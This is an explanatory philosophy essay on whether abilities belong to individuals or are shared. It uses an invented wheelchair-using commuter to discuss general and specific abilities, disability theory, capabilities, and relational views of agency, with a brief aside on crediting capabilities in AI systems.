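# Who has an ability when using it depends on other people and things

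## What an ability is and who can have one

Philosophers use the word "ability" for a power that relates an agent to an action, such as the power to walk, speak French or hit a fastball. People ascribe abilities to one another all the time and rely on them in deciding what to do. For example, Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that a bicycle is no real option for somebody who cannot ride one.

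Using almost any ability requires something besides the person who uses it. A pianist needs a piano that somebody else built, and a commuter needs a road and perhaps a bus driver. Some philosophers think this dependence applies only to using an ability, so the ability itself still belongs to the individual. Others conclude that the individual shares the ability with the people and things it depends on, and a few conclude that individuals do not have abilities at all.

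In an invented case, Ana uses a wheelchair and works in an office across town. She gets there on a bus with a ramp that comes down only when the driver lowers it. Whether Ana can get to work depends on which of several kinds of ability "can" refers to, though most people would readily say yes.

### Powers, dispositions and abilities

The broadest term is *power*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last revised 2025), powers include every possibility inherent in a thing or an agent. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when something strikes it, and it stays fragile while it sits untouched in a cupboard. Philosophers call this kind of power a disposition. Abilities also persist when they aren't being used. A woman with her arms folded still has the ability to raise one.

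An object can have a disposition and still not show it when tested. In *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, Clarke discusses a vase with protective packing inside it. A knock that would normally shatter the vase leaves it whole, because the packing masks its fragility, but the vase is still as fragile as before. Parallels like this between dispositions and abilities have persuaded some philosophers that abilities are dispositions of a certain kind. Clarke has doubts about that, and the question is still open.

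An ability is a power that belongs to an agent and relates that agent to an action. The first condition excludes the powers of things like a glass, and the second excludes many of an agent's own powers. For example, understanding a French sentence happens in a competent listener and is not typically an action, so the power to understand French is not an ability in this sense. The power to speak a French sentence is an ability because speaking is an action.

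Ana's trip involves all these types of power. Her chair has a disposition to roll when she pushes the wheels. The lowered ramp gives her a way onto the bus, an opportunity for action that the psychologist James Gibson called an affordance because the surroundings provide it. Affordances already depend on both the surroundings and the agent. As Kikkert and Segundo-Ortin explain in *Disability, Affordances, and the Dogma of Harmony* (2024), a slope affords climbing only to an agent strong enough to climb it. Ana's power to understand the driver's announcement is not an ability, but her power to ask for the ramp is. The driver also has an ability, to lower the ramp, while the bus has no abilities.

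This definition is imprecise, because philosophers disagree about what counts as an action or an agent, and both notions have borderline cases. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, uses "ability" more broadly. She counts smelling and digesting as "non-agentive" abilities, and she allows that a statement of ability may be about a group of agents. The second point matters more here. Anyone who says that the whole arrangement of Ana, driver and bus has the ability to get to work must explain how this fits the condition that only agents have abilities. Either the arrangement is itself an agent, or the agents within it have the ability together, or the condition must be dropped.

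Ability also seems to differ from knowing how. A retired ski instructor whose knees have given out may still know how to ski, and can still teach it, even though she can't get down the slope. Likewise, Ana still knows how to get to work during a bus strike, even though she can't get there. Some philosophers reply that the instructor keeps an ability in a looser sense, because she would succeed if circumstances were suitable.

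### General and specific ability

Suppose a trained tennis player is at the service line with a racquet and ball, and nothing prevents her from serving. She has the *specific ability* to serve, which means that she is in a position to do it here and now. If she had no racquet and were miles from the nearest court, she couldn't serve, but in a clear sense she would still be able to, since she has the training and has served many times before. She would still have the *general ability* to serve, which an agent keeps even when her present circumstances prevent her from using it.

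On a Monday when the bus arrives with a working ramp and a willing driver, Ana has the specific ability to get to work. On Tuesday the ramp jams and she loses that ability, but she keeps her general ability, just as the tennis player does after losing a racquet.

Ana can have the specific ability even if the ramp is not already down. Clarke's *I Didn't Think of That* gives a similar case. Suppose you cannot change a light bulb in the next minute unless a ladder stands beneath it, and no ladder will stand there. You may still be able to change the bulb, because there is a ladder against the wall and you could easily move it. A missing condition rules out the ability only if you cannot supply that condition in time. Ana can get the ramp lowered by asking, though unlike moving the ladder, this depends on another person's choice. If the driver would refuse, she could not get the ramp lowered,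 just as you could not move the ladder if it were locked away.

Ana has her general ability wherever she goes, but Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that it is her own. People assess a general ability against a set of hypothetical circumstances, not the agent's current ones. Someone who says "I can play tennis" means on a regulation court in decent weather, so failing to play in a desert sandstorm would not be a counterexample. Kittle imagines a man called Marvin who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to one particular song. Marvin has this general ability even in a silent room, but it covers a very restricted range of circumstances.

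Ana's ability, too, holds only in a certain range of circumstances. She has the general ability to get to work by bus relative to a city with ramps and cooperative drivers, but not relative to one where every bus has steps. Her colleagues' ability is also limited, since they could not get to work by bus in a city without roads, but nobody mentions the roads because they are nearly always there. Much of the disagreement about Ana could be about which circumstances should go unmentioned.

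In ordinary speech, needing a device or a parent's help does not stop people from ascribing an ability to someone. Kittle quotes a conversation in which a doctor learns that a patient with crippled hands can write. Her husband readily ascribes the ability to her, explaining that she touches the keys of a very sensitive keyboard with a "wand". In an interview in *People as Affordances Building Disability Worlds* (2022), a man called Ahmet recalls his primary school in Turkey, which he reached by a village road at a time when he could walk only by holding on to walls. Asked whether he was able to attend classes, he says "of course" and then "but", adding that his father helped by carrying him there in his arms. Such remarks don't settle whose ability it is, because "able" is as flexible as "can". The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin observed that "can" sometimes ascribes only an ability, sometimes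 only an opportunity, and sometimes both. Ahmet may have meant only that he had the opportunity to attend school.

On one view, general ability is more basic than specific ability, and a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. Ana then has her general ability before the bus arrives, and the bus gives her the chance to use it. The philosopher John Maier reverses the order, holding that to have a general ability is to have the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. On his view, Ana's general ability consists in a pattern of mornings on which she can make the trip, all of which include a ramp and a driver. The ability is still Ana's alone, but the driver is part of the account of her general ability as well as of her opportunity to use it.

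### Narrow and wide ability

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin instead distinguishes abilities that depend only on what is inside the agent from those that also depend on her surroundings. An agent has a *narrow ability* if she has "what it takes", which Vihvelin describes as the skill or know-how for the action and the physical and psychological capacity to use it. By her test, two people who are exactly alike inside and live under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. To have a *wide ability*, the agent must also have the means and the opportunity to act, with nothing external in her way. Discussing Vihvelin's view, Clarke says that a guitarist lacks the wide ability to play if the only guitar is in a closet that will not open, or if a "guitar bully" will tackle anyone who reaches for it.

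If an exact duplicate of Ana lived in a city where every bus has steps, she would steer her chair, read the timetable and get a driver's attention as well as Ana does. The two would have the same narrow abilities, but only Ana would have the wide ability to get to work by bus.

On Clarke's reading, wide ability is the same as specific ability. Narrow ability, however, differs from general ability. A guitarist who is asleep keeps the general ability to play but loses the narrow one, because sleep takes away her capacity to use her skill. The table compares the kinds of ability for Ana, as a defender of individual ability would fill it in.

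| Ana's situation | General ability to get to work | Narrow ability | Specific or wide ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the stop, ramp working, driver willing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At the stop, ramp jammed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asleep at home | Yes | No | No |

A critic would object to the column for narrow ability. Ana's internal make-up plainly gives her the ability to steer and to ask for the ramp, but it may not give her the ability *to get to work*. Vihvelin's definition doesn't settle whether it does. If getting to work requires a ramp, then nobody has that ability narrowly, and Ana's narrow abilities cover only her own part of the trip. Clarke suggests that "narrow ability" is a term of art, and that the duplication test may stipulate which abilities count as narrow. He also notes that, on some theories of mind, what a person is thinking about depends partly on her history and environment.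 Internal duplicates could then differ in which thoughts they are able to have, and so perhaps in what they are able to do on purpose.

In the article *Agents' abilities* (2003), Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from the ability to do something intentionally. Anyone who does something has the simple ability to do it, so a person who happens to roll a six with a fair die was able to roll it. Intentional ability requires some control over the result, though philosophers disagree about how much.

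If Ana reaches the office once because a ramp happened to be stuck down, she was able to get there in the simple sense. If drivers nearly always respond when she asks, she can get there intentionally. Mele adds a more reliable kind of ability, one that supports making promises. Whether Ana can promise to be at her desk at nine depends heavily on how well the bus company maintains its ramps.

### Hers, hers in part, or not hers

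Everyone in the dispute agrees that Ana's trip to work depends on other people and things. They can also agree about which mornings she is in a position to make it. They disagree about whether, when Ana can get to work, the ability is hers, hers only in part, or not hers at all.

Those who say the ability is hers treat the ramp and the driver as things she needs in order to use an ability she already has. Many of them assume that an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The ability's dependence on her surroundings does not by itself refute their view, because a person can have a status that depends on other people without sharing it with them, as a landlord does with tenants.

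If the ability is only partly Ana's, she shares it with the driver and perhaps others. Some abilities are clearly shared in something like this way. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, points out that "we" may be able to carry a table across the room when "I" cannot. It is less clear that riding a bus is similar.

*The Meaning of Ability and Disability* (Reynolds, 2019) gives the most sweeping answer, which is that bodies do not have abilities, because "ability" refers to relations between a body and its context. Reynolds calls the opposite assumption the "dogma of individual ability". In a Truthout interview, *Ableism Organizes Most Social Life. How Do We Dismantle It?*, he describes abilities as functions of relationships shaped by access. Koshak and Reynolds (2024), in *Ability*, find the same assumption in political theories that picture a person as the owner of her capacities. Reynolds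 can agree that Ana gets to work every day and still deny that the ability to do so is a property of hers.

The choice between these answers has practical consequences, most obviously for disability. If having a disability means lacking an ability, as some theorists hold, it matters whether the lack is in Ana or in a city without ramps. The medical model of disability locates the problem in the person's body, while the social model locates it in what society has built and expects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, the medical model gives no principled reason to prefer rebuilding the environment to compensation or a cure, whereas many think the social model does. The choice also affects credit and responsibility. People praise an achievement partly for the ability behind it, and Ana has an excuse for being late if the driver went past without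 stopping, but normally has none if she forgot to set off.

The question of who has an ability also arises when people test AI systems. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a 2026 scheme that sorts what language models can do into 18 capabilities, including reasoning and attention. But a model, the trained neural network at the core of such a system, often works inside a scaffold, the software that prompts it, runs it repeatedly, and gives it tools and a memory. When the two together finish a task that the model could not finish alone, testers have to decide which of them to credit with the capability.

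## The modest argument that some abilities are shared

Ana can get to work only when a driver lowers the ramp. The modest interdependence argument starts from facts like this and concludes that her ability to get to work is not hers alone. It is modest because it agrees with common sense that many abilities belong to one person. Ana's ability to hum a tune or add up a bill may still be hers alone. A radical counterpart extends the conclusion to every ability. Both names are working labels. Both arguments are reconstructed from the work of philosophers of disability, and the numbered steps below are not quotations.

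### From needing help to sharing an ability

Applied to Ana, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Ana cannot use her ability to get to work unless a driver lowers the ramp.
2. An agent has an ability alone only if she could use it without particular other people or things.
3. Therefore, the ability to get to work is not Ana's alone.

The first premise is true in Ana's city, though any driver on the route will do. If she shares her ability, it isn't obvious whether she shares it with this morning's driver or with all the drivers on the rota. The argument is even harder to apply to things like the ramp, which cannot share an ability if only agents have them. If Ana needed only a ramp, the argument would imply that her ability was not hers alone, even though there would be nobody else to share it.

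The first premise is enough to support the conclusion that the ability is Ana's but depends on her surroundings. The conclusion that the ability is not hers alone requires the second premise as well. Even together, the two premises do not show that the ability is not hers at all. When a couple own a house jointly, the house is still the wife's, though not hers alone.

So the argument depends on the second premise, where "alone" could mean two things. If it means "without help", the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion only repeats that Ana needs a driver. If it means that nobody else has a share, the conclusion is interesting, but the premise is no longer obvious. A woman can be the sole owner of a boat that takes four people to launch. Anyone who wants the interesting conclusion has to explain why needing help to use an ability means sharing the ability, when needing help to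 launch a boat doesn't mean sharing ownership of it.

### Dependence, care and assistance

Some disabilities show that surroundings can affect even the parts of action that seem most internal. In *Agency and Disability*, Timpe discusses Parkinson's disease, which often makes it hard to start and keep moving. Patients have much more trouble starting a movement on their own than when somebody tells them to make it. A fire alarm or a flood can bring back almost normal movement for a minute or so.

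The patient may have the capacity all along, with the command or the alarm letting him use it, or the capacity itself may come and go with his surroundings. The first reading fits the medical textbook that Timpe quotes, which infers that the brain's basic pathways for voluntary action must be intact and that the disease interferes with their normal use. Timpe draws a similar distinction for agency in general. People's capacities may depend on their environment, so that changing the environment changes what they are able to do. Or only the exercise of those capacities may depend on it, a "slightly more modest claim" that he thinks is certainly true.

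Timpe (2019), in *Moral Ecology, Disabilities, and Human Agency*, makes the bolder claim that no one's agency, disabled or not, is simply a function of their intrinsic properties. But even this doesn't show that abilities are shared. If a nurse's command gives a man back his ability to stand up, his ability depends on the nurse, but it would take a further argument to show that the ability is partly hers.

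Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher who draws on her life with her cognitively disabled daughter, Sesha, gives other people a larger role. In her book *Love's Labor* she argues that dependency is an unavoidable part of human life, and that people who care for dependents come to need support themselves. Her model for this support is the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Without that help, the mother might not be able to care for the child on a bad night.

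Timpe cites Kittay's warning that overstating the independence of people without disabilities can further disenfranchise people with disabilities. He sees this danger in the World Health Organization's definition of intellectual disability, which mentions "a reduced ability to cope independently" and so suggests that everyone else copes alone.

Much of the dependency that Kittay describes falls outside the modest argument, however, because the first premise is about help that an agent needs when she uses the ability. Ana learned to talk from the people who raised her, but she doesn't need them there to talk now. If help in acquiring an ability also gave the helper a share, hardly any ability would be one person's alone. Some philosophers would welcome that result. Koshak and Reynolds, for example, think it is not enough to follow Kittay's suggestion and add dependents and carers to existing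 theories of what people can do.

Personal assistance is a better case for the modest argument than the bus. Many disabled people employ assistants to help them wash, dress, eat or work, and a good assistant can be hard to replace. *Disability as Inability* (Gregory 2020) quotes the British writer Jenny Morris, who distinguishes being unable to move one's body, which she calls an impairment, from being unable to get out of bed because no help is available, which she calls a disability. By the same reasoning, a woman who has the help is able to get out of bed. But her assistant does most of the lifting, so it may seem that the two of them have this ability together.

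Whether that is right seems to depend on who does what. If a woman dictates a letter and her assistant types it, she has written the letter and the assistant has not. If she says only "tell them no, politely" and the assistant finds the words, the letter is partly the assistant's work. Getting up is somewhere in between. A woman who decides when to get up and directs the lift does part of it, unlike an unconscious patient whom nurses move from one bed to another.

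Many disabled people would not want to describe their abilities as shared. Activists in the independent living movement, which grew from around 1970, have long argued that being independent means controlling the help you get, not managing without it. The philosopher David DeVidi, whom Timpe quotes, similarly writes that when people get support in making decisions, moving part of the process outside the person "does not undermine the claim to autonomy". An employer who told a job applicant that half of her ability belonged to her assistant would not help her. An ability could be shared even if it were unwelcome or harmful to say so. But a person can take dependency as seriously as Kittay does and still think that the applicant's abilities are her own.

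### If disability is a lack of ability

On some theories, what counts as a person's ability also decides whether she is disabled. Gregory argues that to be disabled is to be less able to do something than is typical, partly because of atypical features of one's body and not because of other people's attitudes to those features. "Typical" means most common among human beings of the same sex and stage of development. Gregory measures degrees of ability by how difficult an action is or how long it takes. Someone with constant fatigue may be able to do each of her tasks but unable to work a 42-hour week.

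The word "partly" means that a person's surroundings can also contribute to a disability. Gregory imagines a blind person who cannot read *War and Peace*, partly because of her body and partly because there is no copy in braille. If somebody supplies one, her ability rises to the typical level and she is no longer disabled in that context, though she probably still is in others. By the same reasoning, Ana is disabled with respect to getting to work when the ramp is jammed, and fixing it can end that disability without any change in her body.

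Elizabeth Barnes rejects this kind of theory in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). Gregory reports several of her objections:

- Most people can roll their tongues, but those who can't are not disabled.
- Petite women lack some typical abilities because of their size, and they are not disabled either.
- Racism can leave people unable to do things partly because of how their bodies look, which does not make them disabled.

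Gregory accepts that being unable to roll your tongue is, strictly speaking, a disability, but he thinks it is too trivial to mention. Similarly, if you have ten pence in your pocket and a friend on the way to the pub asks whether you brought any money, "yes" would be true but misleading. He answers the second objection by saying that petite women are within the typical range, and he adds the condition about attitudes to deal with the third.

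Elsen (2025), in *Challenges for the Inability Theory of Disability*, argues that Gregory would have to call far more things trivial disabilities than he suggests. If descriptions of actions can be as specific as you like, almost any unusual bodily feature, such as left-handedness, makes somebody less able to do something. Gregory could say that left-handed people are still within the typical range, but a range that generous may also include people with presbyopia, the loss of near focus with age, because it is very common. Yet a woman who sews for a living and has no access to glasses seems clearly disabled by it.

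The condition about attitudes has an odd result for abilities that depend on other people. Suppose the ramp works, but the driver won't lower it because he dislikes having wheelchair users on his bus. Ana is as stuck as she would be if the ramp had jammed. But on Gregory's definition, she is disabled only if the ramp has jammed, because otherwise the driver's attitude to her body explains why she is stuck. Gregory also accepts that an inability can be partly a disability and partly not. An example is a person who can't get to work because city planners neglected access, partly through carelessness and partly because they thought disabled people belonged at home.

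Elsen doubts that Gregory can justify this condition. Gregory includes it because it matches how people ordinarily classify disabilities, but those classifications are prone to error, and other people's attitudes are central to many disabled people's accounts of their lives. This seems a serious problem for a theory that has to cover Ana, since what she lacks on a bad morning may be somebody's goodwill.

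Barnes's account does not make disability depend on ability in this way. She holds that a person is physically disabled if her bodily condition is among those the disability rights movement seeks justice for, according to the movement's rules for judging solidarity. Kikkert and Segundo-Ortin explain that under these rules a cluster of features matters, including whether people see the body as atypical and whether it makes ordinary tasks harder. So Ana could count as disabled even in a city with perfect ramps, regardless of who had the ability to get her to work. Gregory objects that the movement could be wrong about the rules themselves, whereas Barnes allows only for mistakes in applying them.

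If an ability-based theory is right, how disabled Ana is depends on which abilities count. If only her narrow abilities count, she is equally disabled with or without ramps. But if abilities that depend on ramps, drivers and assistants count too, then on a good morning she is as able to get to work as her colleagues are.

Either way, the same rule has to apply to everybody. Ana's colleagues need a driver to stop for them, and they board by steps built to suit their legs. If we count their steps but leave out Ana's ramp, she will look less able than they are only because we counted differently. Deciding who has the ability also doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, treatment may be the best or only feasible remedy even for a disadvantage that society causes.

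Ana's ability can include the ramp in this sense without being shared. Gregory holds that abilities depend on the environment but still ascribes them to individual people. *An ecological approach to modeling disability* (2018) goes further by rejecting the assumption that disabilities are individual properties. It treats disabling conditions as properties of organisms embedded in sets of environments. That may be a reason to describe Ana and her city together, but it does not show that the driver shares in her ability.

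### The violinist's violin

The second premise seems to confuse what an agent needs to use an ability with who has that ability. It implies that a violinist's ability to play is not hers alone, because she cannot play without a violin. Few people would accept this, even though a good instrument contributes a great deal to the sound. Like the tennis player without a racquet, she keeps all of her general ability while her violin is away for repair.

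A defender of the modest argument could try to narrow the premise to exclude the violinist by counting only unusual needs, since every violinist needs a violin but few bus passengers need a ramp. But this would make Ana's ability shared, and her colleagues' abilities theirs alone, merely because there are more of them. If most people used wheelchairs, Ana's ability would become hers alone. Counting only unusual needs also brings back the idea of a self-sufficient majority, which Kittay and Timpe reject.

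It seems better to count only dependence on other people, because a driver acts and can refuse to, unlike a violin. This version also treats Ana and her colleagues alike, because the driver has to stop for all of them. However, a chess champion can't win without an opponent who chooses to play, and the opponent has no share in the champion's ability to win. That may be because the opponent isn't trying to help, but trying to help isn't enough for a share either. A barber can't give you a decent haircut unless you sit still, and although you do so in order to help, the ability to cut hair is the barber's.

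It is more plausible that an ability is shared when the other person does part of the action. Beethoven's "Kreutzer" Sonata is for violin and piano. The violinist can play her part alone, but she can't perform the sonata without a pianist, whose playing is as much a part of the performance as hers. This suggests replacing the second premise with a narrower one: an agent does not have an ability alone if somebody else must do part of the action. The two musicians would then share the ability to perform the sonata. Albertzart would call this ability a relation between them, not a property of the pair. The new premise does not apply to the violin, which is not a person, or to the chess and haircut cases, because the opponent's moves are not part of winning and sitting still is not part of cutting hair.

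The new premise's implications for Ana are less clear. Lowering the ramp may be part of getting her to work, or it may only be necessary for getting her there. The answer also seems to depend on how we describe the action. If the action is catching the bus, Ana does nearly all of it. If it is travelling from her home to her office, the driver does a large part, as he does for every other passenger. The ability to get to work would then be shared for anyone who commutes by bus, train or taxi, and the ramp would have little to do with why Ana's is shared.

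A defender could instead keep the original premise and accept that the violinist's ability is not hers alone. That is consistent, but almost every ability would then count as shared, because a dancer needs a floor and even Ana's humming needs air.

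## The radical argument that no ability belongs to an individual

Defenders of the radical interdependence argument hold that no ability belongs to an individual, because every ability depends on people and things beyond the individual. Even humming needs air, so they accept that it doesn't belong to the person humming, though most people would take that result as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. On this view, Ana and her colleagues are in the same position, because the ability to get to work doesn't belong to any of them individually.

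### The dogma of individual ability

The philosopher Joel Michael Reynolds comes closest to saying that no ability belongs to an individual, and he argues from the history of ideas about the body. In Plato's dialogue *Crito*, Socrates asks whether life is worth living with a corrupted body in bad condition, and Crito answers that it is not. Reynolds takes this as an early case of judging the worth of a life by the state of the body. He thinks people can make that judgment only if they suppose that a body can lack something. Aristotle called blindness a privation, the absence of something a creature would naturally have, and Kant described infirmities of the mind as a lack. According to Reynolds, neither of them really asked what an ability is, and both took the dogma of individual ability for granted.

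Reynolds rejects the idea that a person's abilities are her own, and treats that idea as a sign of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. This goes further than saying that abilities are relational and that bodies don't have them. You could accept both of those claims and still think that Ana has abilities, since on the usual definition abilities belong to agents.

The positive argument takes up little more than a paragraph, and Reynolds admits in a note that calling abilities relational only begins to explain what they are. The argument lacks a reason to think that something relational cannot belong to one person. The status of landlord is relational and still belongs to the landlord. Ana's ability could likewise consist entirely in her relations to ramps and drivers and still be hers.

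The moral argument also leaves out a premise. "Her life is worth less" follows from "she cannot see" only if the worth of a life depends on what a person can do. Anyone can reject that premise and still say that the inability to see is hers. Giving up the idea that individuals have abilities would not guarantee a better attitude either, because a prejudiced person could still say that some relations between bodies and their surroundings are not worth living in.

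Reynolds (2018), in *The Extended Body*, proposes understanding what people can do as they age in terms of an "extended body" rather than individual capacity. Reynolds (2021), in *Heidegger, Embodiment, and Disability*, develops the idea from a lecture in which the German philosopher Martin Heidegger discusses a pitcher. The pitcher can be a pitcher only because it has sides and a base, a potter shaped it, and somebody pours from it, even though it looks independent. Reynolds calls these things "mediational supports" and the resulting view "ability as access". The supports include features of the user's body, such as opposable thumbs, and a sufficient supply of oxygen.

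In *Ableism and Ageism*, Reynolds and Landre apply the same idea to people. They would replace "I can" and "I cannot" with "I can access this" and "I cannot access this", and they call the common-sense idea of personal ability "little more than a ruse". However, "I" is still the subject of both new sentences. One person can have access that another lacks, so ability could still belong to individuals even if it is a matter of access. A fuller account may appear in *The Meaning of Disability*, a book that Reynolds (2026) lists in a CV as due in 2028.

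### Ability as a possession

Koshak and Reynolds try to explain why individual ability seems so obvious. They draw on the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who argued in 1962 that seventeenth-century political thought rests on "possessive individualism", and that modern liberal democracies have inherited it. He summed this up in seven propositions. One is that freedom from dependence on the wills of others makes a man human. Another is that the individual is essentially the owner of his own person and capacities, and owes nothing to society for them. Koshak and Reynolds conclude that the possessive individual is independent, comes before everything else in the theory, and is able only insofar as he possesses. They add that the Latin root of "possession" is related to words for being able and having power.

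The proposition about ownership combines two claims, that a person owns her abilities and that she owes nothing to others for them, and someone can accept the first without the second. A surgeon may think that her skill is hers and also that she owes it to her teachers and to the taxpayers who paid for her training. And "having" an ability need not mean owning it, whatever the history of the word. People have sisters, colds and accents without owning them. Macpherson's individual can also sell his capacity to labour, but a plumber who sells a day's work still knows how to fit a tap afterwards. So the criticism applies to theories that treat abilities as property for which the owner owes nothing to others, and not to everyone who says that an individual has an ability.

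Koshak and Reynolds's main example of a modern theory in this tradition is the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who builds on work by the economist Amartya Sen. The approach assesses a country by what its people can do and be, not just by its national income. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and argues that a society must bring everyone up to an ample threshold in each.

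Koshak and Reynolds examine only the capability of life. Nussbaum describes it as being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length, and not dying before one's life is "so reduced as to be not worth living". They make three criticisms:

- The definition is circular, because it defines life as an ability by asserting that it is one.
- It is narrow, because it assumes without argument that an ability is an individual possession.
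- It is naive, because it relies on common-sense ideas about which lives are worth living.

The charge of naivety seems fair, because people have often misjudged disabled people's lives, but it is irrelevant to who has abilities. The charge of circularity is weaker. Nussbaum is listing what people should be able to do, and she can do that without defining "able", just as a school can write a syllabus without defining "teach".

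Nussbaum has an answer to the charge of narrowness. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she distinguishes internal capabilities from combined ones. Internal capabilities are developed states of a person, such as her skills, health and training. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities plus the social, political and economic conditions in which she can use them. Someone who has learned to argue about politics has the internal capability for political speech, but she lacks the combined one if her government jails its critics. Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are combined capabilities. Koshak and Reynolds do not discuss this distinction, and they treat "capability" and "ability" as interchangeable because, they say, Nussbaum does not distinguish between the two.

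So when the ramp jams, Ana lacks the combined capability to get to work by bus, and Nussbaum would say a just city has to fix the ramp. She also thinks people usually develop even their internal capabilities through their families, schools and societies. Her view is very different from the one Macpherson describes, in which people own their abilities and owe society nothing for them.

Part of the criticism still applies, because a combined capability still belongs to one person. Nussbaum assigns capabilities to individuals because a group can do well while some of its members do badly. If a household owns one car and the husband never lets his wife drive it, crediting the household with the ability to get to work would hide what she cannot do. D'Agata (2017), in *Agency, socially contemplated*, complains that writers on capabilities have mostly neglected how agents depend on one another,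 but counts Sen's work on households as an exception. Sen describes family members who must cooperate to produce anything and then conflict over who gets what. When people depend on each other this closely, it may be even more important to identify what each of them can do.

### Relations before individuals

Koshak and Reynolds say that the alternative to the possessive picture is "a far more radical concept of interdependency", but they don't work it out, and their chapter ends with questions for further research. The argument needs something like these steps, which are a reconstruction:

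1. Every action draws on a network of people, things and conditions.
2. The network settles which actions are possible.
3. Whatever settles which actions are possible is what has the ability.
4. Therefore, the network has the ability, and no individual does.

The conclusion goes a little beyond Reynolds, who doesn't say that the network has the ability. Every action does draw on a network if air and gravity count as parts of one. But it is much less obvious that whatever settles which actions are possible has the ability, since voters settle who becomes mayor without holding the office themselves.

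One metaphysical defence of this argument is that relations come before individuals. If so, there is no ready-made person for the ability to belong to, and the network is the only candidate left. The French sociologist Bruno Latour gives a version of this defence in "A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans", a chapter of *Pandora's Hope*. He starts with two slogans about guns. "Guns kill people" suggests that a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal, while "people kill people" suggests that a gun is a neutral tool. Latour thinks both sides wrongly assume that the person and the gun already have fixed natures. He argues that when somebody picks up the gun, the two form a new agent, a "citizen-gun", which may have a new goal. A man who wanted only to injure someone may now want to kill. The gun also changes, from a sporting gun into a weapon.

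Latour concludes that action is a property of a whole association of entities. He thinks a headline announcing that "man flies" is mistaken, because flying belongs to an association that includes planes, airports, launch pads and ticket counters. His account does not start with fully formed human subjects, though he allows that it may end with them.

The example of the gun shows only that what a man holds can change what he wants and what he can do. But if we treat the man with the gun as a different agent from the man without it, we can no longer give the natural description, that one man picked up a gun, became more dangerous, and later put it down.

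In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist Hanson (2009) makes explicit the inference on which the argument depends. If an action needs several human and nonhuman participants, then the agent that performs it consists of all of them. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the agent is the student together with the database, the hardware and the software. Hanson points out that people have often located agency outside the individual. Black Elk, a Sioux healer, credited his cures to a power that came through him rather than to himself. However, the variety of such beliefs shows only that people can think of agents differently, and doesn't establish which way is right.

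Hanson argues that extended agents explain changes in responsibility that individuals cannot. Suppose a girl rides a bicycle, later learns to drive, and eventually becomes President of the United States, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows enormously, although she is the same careful person throughout. Hanson's explanation is that there are three agents: the woman with a bicycle, the woman with a car, and the woman with nuclear weapons. A simpler explanation is that one woman can do more damage with a missile than with a bicycle. This also makes sense of her father's warning, when she learns to drive, that she now has to be more careful, since he is addressing the same person who rode the bicycle.

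One objection is that tools only help to cause an action, while people perform it. In one of Hanson's examples, a rescuer goes down a well on a rope to save a toddler, while her partner holds the other end and pulls them out. The rope does not seem to be a rescuer. Hanson replies that it can be impossible to separate what people and machines contribute, especially when a computer system learns and changes by itself. He adds that we already credit a person as a whole, without working out how much of her behaviour comes from her genes, upbringing or training. This might justify treating some complicated systems as units. But Hanson accepts that in the rescue it is easy to say what each person and the rope did, and the same is true of Ana, her driver and the ramp.

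Latour and Hanson are both writing about action. Applying their arguments to ability creates a further problem, because people keep abilities that they aren't using. Hanson says that everyday extended agents form for a particular task and dissolve when it is finished. So no agent made up of student and catalogue exists while the student is asleep, but the student still has the general ability to use a library catalogue. A defender could say that the network exists all the time in a looser form, but would then need to explain what belongs to it.

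Hanson leaves out gravity and oxygen because they are so constant, and other things because they contribute so little. This is sensible when discussing responsibility but less helpful for deciding what has an ability, because gravity is as necessary to the rescue as the rope is. Latour does not insist on fixed boundaries. He counts an overhead projector as one thing, or hardly as anything, until it breaks down and the repairers find a hundred parts in it. If the boundaries of a network depend on our interests in this way, then what has the ability depends on them too. And if we include everything that an action needs, Ana's network and her driver's will overlap so much that it is hard to tell her abilities from his.

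### The harm in individual credit

The other defense of the radical argument is the political claim that ascribing abilities to individuals hides the support everyone receives and harms people whose support is unusual or missing. Either the political or the metaphysical defense could be right even if the other is wrong.

Koshak and Reynolds find an example of the harm in animal ethics. Some philosophers argue that certain animals deserve equal moral consideration because their capacities exceed those of some humans. Peter Singer asks readers to imagine an institution whose inmates are well below the normal human level intellectually and cannot speak, but have rich social lives. He expects readers to picture intellectually disabled people, then reveals that the inmates are chimpanzees in a zoo. Koshak and Reynolds object that the thought experiment works only if readers already see disabled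 people as incapable, and that Singer never shows what disabled people can and cannot do. Kittay once suggested that Singer take his students to a community of people with severe disabilities.

That is a strong objection to careless judgements about ability, but it fits poorly with the view that nobody has any. If Singer underestimates what disabled people can do, then there are things they can do, perhaps with support that he overlooks. The remedy would be to describe their abilities more accurately. In *When Moral Responsibility Theory Met My Philosophy of Disability*, Tremain similarly argues that theories of moral responsibility add to injustice by treating disability as a disadvantageous personal characteristic when it is an effect of power. But one can reject that view of disability and still think that disabled people have abilities of their own.

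The political theorist Krause, in *Agency*, gives the most developed account of the harm. She thinks the habit of equating agency with intentional choice and control has two bad effects. People feel no responsibility for problems such as climate change and unconscious bias, because no individual intends or controls them. They also neglect the associations and social movements that make individuals effective, and then feel powerless without knowing why.

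According to Krause, agency requires initiative and an effect on the world, and the effect depends on how other people and things respond. A lecturer who steps up to the lectern can begin the course only if her students treat this as the beginning. As a student, Krause raised funds door to door in a rich white suburb with a young black man she calls David. When he was late for his lift, the manager told him he could at least have run to the car. David answered that if he ran in that neighbourhood, people would think he had stolen a television. He could move his legs as fast as anyone else, but he could not simply run for a car, because people would think he was fleeing a theft.

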